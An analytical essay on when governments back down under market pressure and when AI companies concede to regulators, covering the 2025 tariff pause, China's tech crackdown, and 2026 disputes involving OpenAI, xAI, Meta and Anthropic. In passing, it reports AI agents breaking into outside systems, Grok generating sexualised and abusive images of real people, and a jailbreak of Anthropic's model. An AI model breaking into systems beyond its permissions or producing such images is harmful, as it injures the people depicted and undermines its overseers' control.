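On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from most countries, with much higher rates for many. The S&P 500 fell 11% in two days, and all its sectors declined, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Market Reactions to Tariff Announcements* (2025). Prices of dividend futures implied that investors expected S&P 500 dividends to be 6% to 8% lower over three years, so they evidently did not count on Trump reversing the tariffs quickly.

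Government bond prices then fell too, although investors often buy bonds for safety when shares drop. The yield on ten-year US bonds, which rises as their price falls, climbed half a percentage point in two days, according to Axios' *The "Trump put" wasn't dead, it was just resting* (2025). Higher yields raise the government's borrowing costs.

Early in the afternoon of 9 April, Trump paused the higher tariff rates for 90 days for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day, according to The Daily Upside. The pause softened the tariffs but did not fully reverse them, because the 10% tariff remained and the rate for China rose to 125%.

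The administration gave several explanations for the pause that day. According to Bennett (2025), in *Pool Reports of April 9, 2025*, Trump said people "were getting yippy" and "a little bit afraid", and that he had been watching the bond market. He added that it was not only the bond market. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the pause "his strategy all along". The formal order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025), said more than 75 trading partners had approached the United States. The original tariff order had let Trump lower rates for partners that took significant steps, so the administration had a legal reason to emphasise their cooperation.

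Bessent's account fits poorly with what officials had said a week earlier. Axios' *How the White House talked about tariffs after "Liberation Day"* (2025) quotes a senior official saying on 2 April that the tariffs were "not a negotiation". The next day Commerce Secretary Lutnick said there was no chance that Trump would back off. But officials who planned to bargain would also have denied it, since other countries would have no reason to offer anything if they knew the US was going to retreat.

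Trump's own remarks are stronger evidence because they were mildly embarrassing to him. He said that he had been considering a pause for days, that the decision came together early that morning, and that he had seen people "getting a little queasy" the night before. Harvard economist Jeremy Stein (2025) thought there could be "little doubt" that worries about bonds drove the pause. Paul Ashworth of the research firm Capital Economics, quoted by CBS News, thought Trump withstood the fall in shares but backed down when bonds weakened too.

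The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Donald Trump, ‘The Art of the Deal’ and the ‘TACO’ myth* makes the best objection. It accepts that the bond market hastened the pause, but treats the first tariffs as an opening bid. Trump later reached trade agreements that left tariffs higher than before April, which a simple retreat would not have done. The two accounts are compatible, because the bond market explains why Trump paused on 9 April and bargaining explains why he kept much of what he had announced. It is unknown whether he would have paused a few weeks later if markets had been calm.

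### China's campaign against technology and tutoring companies

China's earlier campaign against its technology companies shows that a government can ignore much larger losses. In November 2020 regulators halted the IPO of Ant Group, a payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April.

In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. When news of the plan spread on 23 July, the US-listed shares of New Oriental fell 54% and those of TAL Education 71%. The government published the ban the next day anyway. By mid-March 2022 the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had lost about two thirds of its value in thirteen months.

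The government's tone changed on 16 March 2022, sixteen months into the campaign, when China's top economic official, Liu He, promised to support the economy and financial markets. The index rose 22% that day. *China's economic pledge stoked investor euphoria* (Chandler, 2022) reported that analysts soon doubted whether President Xi had changed his mind. The committee Liu led had told regulators to finish their work on the large internet companies soon rather than abandon it.

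The campaign then eased slowly. Regulators began approving new games again in April 2022, but in July they fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion. In July 2023 they fined Ant almost $1 billion and said most problems in the internet companies' financial businesses had been fixed. The tutoring ban outlasted the rest of the campaign.

Falling prices probably influenced the timing of Liu's promise, which came a day after the index dropped by about 8%. They explain the end of the campaign less well. Lockdowns and a property slump were weakening the economy in 2022, which gave officials a reason to reassure private business regardless of share prices. By 2023 the companies had also paid fines and reorganised, so regulators had got much of what they wanted.

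China's government backed down over games in a day but held out over tutoring. Tutoring companies lost a larger share of their value, so the size of the fall doesn't explain the difference. The tutoring ban was a priority for China's leaders, who wanted to reduce the cost and stress of raising children. The draft gaming rules came from a single regulator at a time when, as Zheng points out, a property crisis had left the government less able to risk alarming investors. Zheng adds that successful games improve China's image abroad, which gave Beijing another reason to protect the industry.

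### What happens when investors expect a rescue

Share prices combine what many investors know, so economists often advise governments to use them as a guide. But a government that acts on prices also changes them, a drawback that Bond and Goldstein (2015) studied in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*.

Suppose a government introduces a rule without knowing how harmful it is. A minor rule reduces a company's value by 4% and a severe one by 20%, and investors can tell which kind it is. If the government never reverses a rule, the share price falls by 4% or 20%, and officials can infer the harm from the drop.

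Now suppose investors expect the government to keep minor rules but probably lift severe ones, leaving the company with a loss of only 2% from the interruption. If they see an 80% chance of this, a severe rule lowers the price by:

**0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%**

| Chance that the government lifts a severe rule | Fall after a severe rule | Fall after a minor rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% |
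| 50% | 11% | 4% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 4% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 4% |

At 80%, the two falls differ by only 1.6 percentage points, which ordinary daily movements could hide. At 90%, the severe rule causes the smaller fall, so officials who relied on the share price would think it was the milder rule.

Investors' expectation that officials will lift a rule can also keep officials from lifting it. Suppose officials lift a rule only if the share price falls by at least 10%. If the price falls only 5.6% because investors expect the rule to be lifted, the rule stays. If investors then stop expecting officials to lift it, the price falls 20% and officials do.

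Bond and Goldstein's early draft *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009) shows that a government that learns from prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. In the example, suppose half of all rules are severe and most investors cannot tell which. Without rescues, the share falls by the average of 12%, and someone who discovers that the rule is severe can gain 8% of the share's original value by betting on a further fall. With an 80% chance of rescue, the average fall is 4.8% and the possible gain is only 0.8%. Fewer people will then pay for research, so the price will contain less information.

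Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government sometimes does better by committing to rely less on market prices. Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong describe a related danger in another theoretical model, this one about China. If the state intervenes in markets heavily enough, investors may study the government's intentions instead of companies.

Traders' behaviour after April 2025 resembles the example. Axios' *Why the TACO trade is riskier this time around* (2025) described how belief in a retreat kept shares up in October while Trump was threatening China with an additional 100% tariff. In January 2026, Trump threatened European countries with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that only 17% of bettors on the prediction market Polymarket expected all of the tariffs to take effect on 1 February.

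Tsekova and Lee (2026), in *How ‘Trump Always Chickens Out’ guides Wall Street*, pointed out that if investors are so confident Trump will back down that they no longer panic, share prices won't fall far enough to make him do so. Yet shares did fall during the Greenland dispute, and he dropped the threat within days. The economist Arin Dube, cited in Reason (2026), thinks investors' initial calm encourages Trump, so the confrontation can still grow until prices drop.

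### Studies of US policy in 2025 and 2026

Yasaku (2026), of the Japanese research company Daiwa Institute of Research, tried to measure the pressure on Trump in *Reading the “TACO” Index*. The index combines share prices, bond yields, the dollar and the president's approval rating. In disputes over tariffs, the Middle East and the independence of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Trump softened his policy after the index rose. This supports the claim that retreats follow market falls, but it cannot isolate the effect of markets because the index also rises when his approval rating falls.

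*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) comes closer to a test, but for interest rates. It examined whether the Federal Reserve cut rates after political pressure to do so. The link between pressure and cuts was about three times as strong when the analysis included only days on which investors responded to the pressure by betting on a cut. According to the paper, this is consistent with a central bank that responds to markets rather than to what politicians say. Bad economic news could produce the same pattern, since it would lead investors to expect a cut and the central bank to make one. Central bankers also watch markets as part of their job, so the result is weak evidence about how a president or a regulator would respond.

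Researchers have better evidence that policy moves markets than that falling share prices make governments back down. The Bank for International Settlements, in *Understanding the swift market recovery after the April 2025 tariff shock*, attributed most of the rebound in US shares up to mid-May to changes in the tariffs, including the April pause and a truce with China.

A convincing test of whether falling share prices make governments back down would use market falls unrelated to the measure. For example, if a government were more likely to soften its tariffs after a bank failure pushed shares down, the tariffs' own merits would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out that the bank failure changed the policy directly, rather than through share prices.

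### Other causes of a reversal

Lobbying is hard to separate from market pressure because lobbyists use falling prices as an argument. The Washington Examiner's *How Scott Bessent got Trump ‘over the finish line’ on tariff pause* gives Treasury Secretary Bessent much of the credit for the April 2025 pause. If he persuaded Trump by pointing to bond yields, both he and the bond market caused the pause, and it might have come later without either one.

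Court losses are more clearly linked to government reversals than falling share prices are. They ended the fine on OpenAI and led the Pentagon to drop its case against Xiaomi. However, no court had ruled against the tariffs when Trump paused them.

When a government backs down because of concessions or threats from the other side, it can appear to be responding to falling share prices. Investors often treat the easing of US tariffs on China in 2025 as another retreat caused by falling markets. The Institute of Geoeconomics attributes it mainly to China's threat to withhold rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Prices fell before the US eased the tariffs, but that timing is consistent with both explanations.

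Elections probably don't explain these reversals, although they might make a government more sensitive to losses in voters' savings. The US midterms were nineteen months away in April 2025, and China's leaders, who softened the gaming draft in a day, do not face competitive elections.

### One company or the whole market

A fall in the whole market affects pensions, company investment and public confidence, and a fall in government bond prices raises the cost of public debt. The US government spent more than $1 trillion on servicing its debt in 2024, according to CBS News. A fall in one company's shares need not have any of these effects.

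The difference in scale is large even for a company as big as Anthropic. A third of Anthropic's market value on 30 November 2026 was about $630 billion. The S&P 500 lost roughly $5 trillion, about eight times as much, in the two days after the tariff announcement.

ZTE and Nvidia won reversals without such pressure. ZTE's shares were suspended from trading when Trump announced that he would help the company, and Nvidia's value had just reached a record when the government agreed to let it sell the H20 in China. Share prices also do little to explain why the government lifted its order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, since both the Nasdaq and Amazon's shares rose on the first trading day after the order.

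Tencent and NetEase are the best evidence that a fall in a few companies' share prices can be enough to make a government back down. But Tencent was one of the largest companies on the Hong Kong exchange, and its fall damaged confidence in a market that officials were already trying to revive. The tutoring companies were much smaller and traded largely in New York, where foreign investors bore many of the losses.

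A measure against one AI developer could create wider pressure if investors expected the government to treat the others the same way. In early 2024, the seven largest US technology companies made up just over a quarter of the S&P 500, according to Zheng. If their weight were 25%, a 10% fall in all seven would lower the index by 2.5%, less than a quarter of the fall that preceded the tariff pause. To match that fall, the seven would have to lose more than 40% of their value, or many other companies' shares would have to fall too.

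## When do AI companies give way instead?

In many disputes, the company gives way before the government does. AI developers have dropped plans and rewritten rules within days of an official objection, usually before any regulator found that they had broken the law.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 broadly. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. The report came on 25 June 2026, 13 days after the order that took Anthropic's best models offline. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

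OpenAI complied the next day and gave about 20 companies a preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If officials could refuse a company, they had a veto over OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI did not acknowledge there.

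Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* called the preview "government-mandated". No known order compelled OpenAI, but after what had just happened to Anthropic, it had reason to doubt that the government would accept a refusal.

The concession was small. OpenAI released the models widely in July, and no customer lost a product, because none had been using the models yet. The company also objected in writing, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

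### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

On 27 February, the day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI accepted military terms of the kind Anthropic had refused, agreeing that the military could use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

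OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This looks weaker than Anthropic's prohibition, since the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the restriction. OpenAI also kept full control of its safety systems and a role for its own security-cleared staff. The contract limits the models to cloud computing, which OpenAI says rules out running them on a weapon.

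OpenAI then changed the contract again, this time under pressure from outside the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original text protected only Americans' "private information", which left the Pentagon free to analyse personal data bought from brokers. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance that explicitly covers purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

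The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new clause leave room for argument about surveillance that officials call incidental. Still, the Pentagon accepted a written limit on surveillance three days after blacklisting Anthropic, which had insisted on one. It probably did so because OpenAI had already conceded the principle. OpenAI's clause opens by citing existing law, so officials could treat it as a description of what was lawful, whereas Anthropic wanted a separate prohibition.

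### Grok's image tools

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. Elon Musk at first dismissed British moves towards a ban as "any excuse for censorship", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

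xAI retreated in two steps. It first limited Grok's image creation and editing to paying subscribers. About a week later, on 14 January, it announced the wider restrictions described in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation, according to LexisNexis (2026). Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened its own investigation on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

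The January statement contained two restrictions, which some reports treated as one. As quoted by DW, X stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal. xAI kept the image tools as a paid feature and still allowed users to generate these new images in countries that had not outlawed them.

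The announced restrictions were incomplete at first. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), they reportedly did not cover the separate Grok Assistant, and on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT starting 15 January 2026, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that it had built WhatsApp's business system for companies to answer their customers, and that chatbots strained it. Competition authorities worried that Meta was shutting rivals out of a market that was still forming.

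Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms during its investigation. The European Commission opened its own case the same month and warned in February that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. Neither regulator had reached a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

Meta exempted Italian phone numbers in January. In March it offered to admit rival chatbots elsewhere in Europe for twelve months, for a fee of roughly €0.05 to €0.13 per message depending on the country. For a user who receives 20 replies a day, the monthly fee would be:

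**20 × 30 × €0.05 = €30, up to 20 × 30 × €0.13 = €78**

Chatbot subscriptions commonly cost about $20 a month at the time, so a rival would have lost money on most active users. Meta dropped the ban but kept the power to set a price that could have much the same effect.

### The White House accord

OpenAI, xAI and Meta each responded to a specific complaint, whereas the accord of 29 September 2026 was a joint promise made after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. President Trump signed it with Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

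The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies promise robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read both sets of reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no one can enforce it in court. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

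The companies gave up little in the accord and got few promises from the government in return. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, but the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents.

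The FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic became public the next day. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents. The agency had opened the probe that summer, so it was not a response to the accord, and the two companies remained under investigation after signing it.

### The cryptography statement

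Officials soon used the accord. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

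In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping develop new attacks.

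The statement announces no pause. It defends testing models for these abilities before release as best practice and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. Although the statement reads like a refusal, a company could have stopped some of the work without saying so.

It is also unclear how much of this was a concession. Researchers who find a serious weakness often withhold the details until people can protect themselves, so the companies might have kept their methods secret without being asked. The government more clearly gained influence over publication, since the companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

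The White House circulated the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton wrote that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The reported terms of the accord don't mention cryptography. A vague voluntary promise can therefore be more burdensome for a company than it seemed at signing, because officials can later cite it to support new demands.

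### Why companies settle

American companies settle most of the cases that federal agencies bring. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, 2014) found that virtually all of the FTC's roughly 170 privacy complaints had been settled or dropped. *Antitrust Settlements* (Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright, 2013) reported that the FTC had settled more than 90% of its competition cases since 1995. Lawyers commonly say that about 98% of SEC cases settle.

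These rates show that companies rarely fight formal charges to a judgment. They do not mean that a company under investigation has a 90% chance of settling, because they leave out most investigations that end without a complaint, and agencies often negotiate a settlement before filing it together with the complaint.

Legal fees are the most obvious reason to settle, but for a frontier AI developer they are small. Delay costs far more. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $180 million a day. Suppose a fifth of that depended on a new model, and a government kept the model offline during a ten-week lawsuit. The delay would cost about $2.5 billion. Add $20 million for lawyers and a 20% chance of losing and paying a further $1 billion:

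**$0.02 billion + $2.5 billion + 0.2 × $1 billion = about $2.7 billion**

Any concession that costs less than $2.7 billion is then cheaper than going to court. Every figure except revenue is assumed, but delay would be the largest cost under most plausible assumptions, so even a company certain to win would have reason to give way. An upcoming share sale adds to the pressure, as it probably did when Anthropic accepted the government's terms in June.

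A company is under less pressure to give way if its product stays on sale during the case. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under its rules for online platforms, partly over the blue checkmarks on user accounts. X asked an EU court to annul the fine, and could keep operating while it waited for a ruling. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. But X still gave way on some points. That July the Commission had approved its plan for complying with EU rules, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. Companies often agree to change their future conduct while disputing the penalty for past conduct.

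Settling can also help a company in private lawsuits, because US competition law lets plaintiffs use a final judgment against the company as evidence, but generally not a settlement reached before any testimony.

Companies also give way because they are uncertain about the rules. A company that cannot read the standard has no good way to judge whether it would win a dispute about it. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the government's system for reviewing new models did not yet exist, and OpenAI said it was taking the step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. By August there was a voluntary framework, but the White House planned to show it only to selected companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the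 arrangement.

### Are informal threats a good way to regulate?

The legal scholar Tim Wu defended this kind of pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). An agency normally regulates by writing a rule or bringing a case. It can also warn a company, publicly or privately, that it will act unless the company changes something. Wu argued that such threats are most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, such as just after a new technology is invented. A formal rule takes years to write, may be based on a wrong guess about the industry, and is hard to repeal, but an agency can drop a threat as soon as it learns more. Wu found threats much harder to justify in mature industries.

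Frontier AI meets Wu's condition about as well as any industry could. Writing a formal rule on GPT-5.6 would have taken far longer than the few weeks the limits lasted.

Jerry Brito argued in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats let officials avoid the checks on their power. An agency that writes a rule must usually publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court. US courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, so a company that complies with a request may have nothing to challenge. Other companies and the public may never learn of the request.

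Events in 2026 support this objection. Anthropic challenged the orders behind its blacklisting in court and won in part. OpenAI's limited release involved no comparable order for a court to review. VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in secret reviews, and compared the system to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot check whether those decisions were sensible.

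Courts offer companies some protection from government pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten enforcement to make companies punish or suppress someone's speech. But a request to delay a product for security reasons is much harder to challenge on those grounds, and a company that wants good relations with its regulator has little reason to try.

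Publishing the requests would answer part of Brito's objection and keep the flexibility that Wu values. Officials could withhold the technical details of a security flaw but still disclose that they had asked a company to delay a model, under what authority and for how long. Courts would still not review the requests that companies agree to, because those companies do not sue.

### Did giving way bring lasting relief?

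| Concession | What eased afterwards | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI restricts Grok's images, January 2026 | Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks | Investigations by Ofcom and the European Commission |
| Meta readmits rival chatbots, January and March | Rivals could return to WhatsApp, so a temporary EU order became less urgent | The Commission's wider investigation |
| OpenAI accepts the Pentagon's terms, February | It gained classified work | The request to limit GPT-5.6 |
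| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6, June | Wider release in July | Government reviews of later models |
| Developers sign the accord, September | Trump promised not to stifle AI | The FTC's probe and subpoenas |

Concessions worked best when a government had tied a measure to a specific change, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok. They were less effective against investigations of past conduct, because a company can't undo what it has already done. Italy's regulator, for example, fined OpenAI a year and a half after lifting the suspension of ChatGPT.

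Ofcom's case shows that a concession can narrow an investigation without ending it. In October 2026 the regulator said that X had changed its systems to keep pornography from children and from users who had not verified their age, so it would concentrate on illegal content and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cited findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok had still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. The investigation therefore continued partly because the restrictions had not fully worked, and the case is weak evidence of how Ofcom would have treated a company that had fixed the problem.

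Giving way to one authority did little to restrain others. What Indonesia accepted did not bind Ofcom or the Commission, and the FTC did not treat the president's accord as a reason to close its investigation.

Known concessions are also a biased sample. Companies announce changes that make them look responsible, but neither they nor governments have much reason to publicise a request that a company refused. If companies often refuse without consequences, they have less need to give way than the public cases suggest.

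OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough comparison, because OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic did not. OpenAI still received the FTC's demands and the EU's questions in the autumn, as did Anthropic. But the Pentagon never blacklisted OpenAI, and there is no public record of the government forcing one of its models offline after launch. The difference may be partly luck, since the jailbreak that alarmed officials in June was in Anthropic's model.
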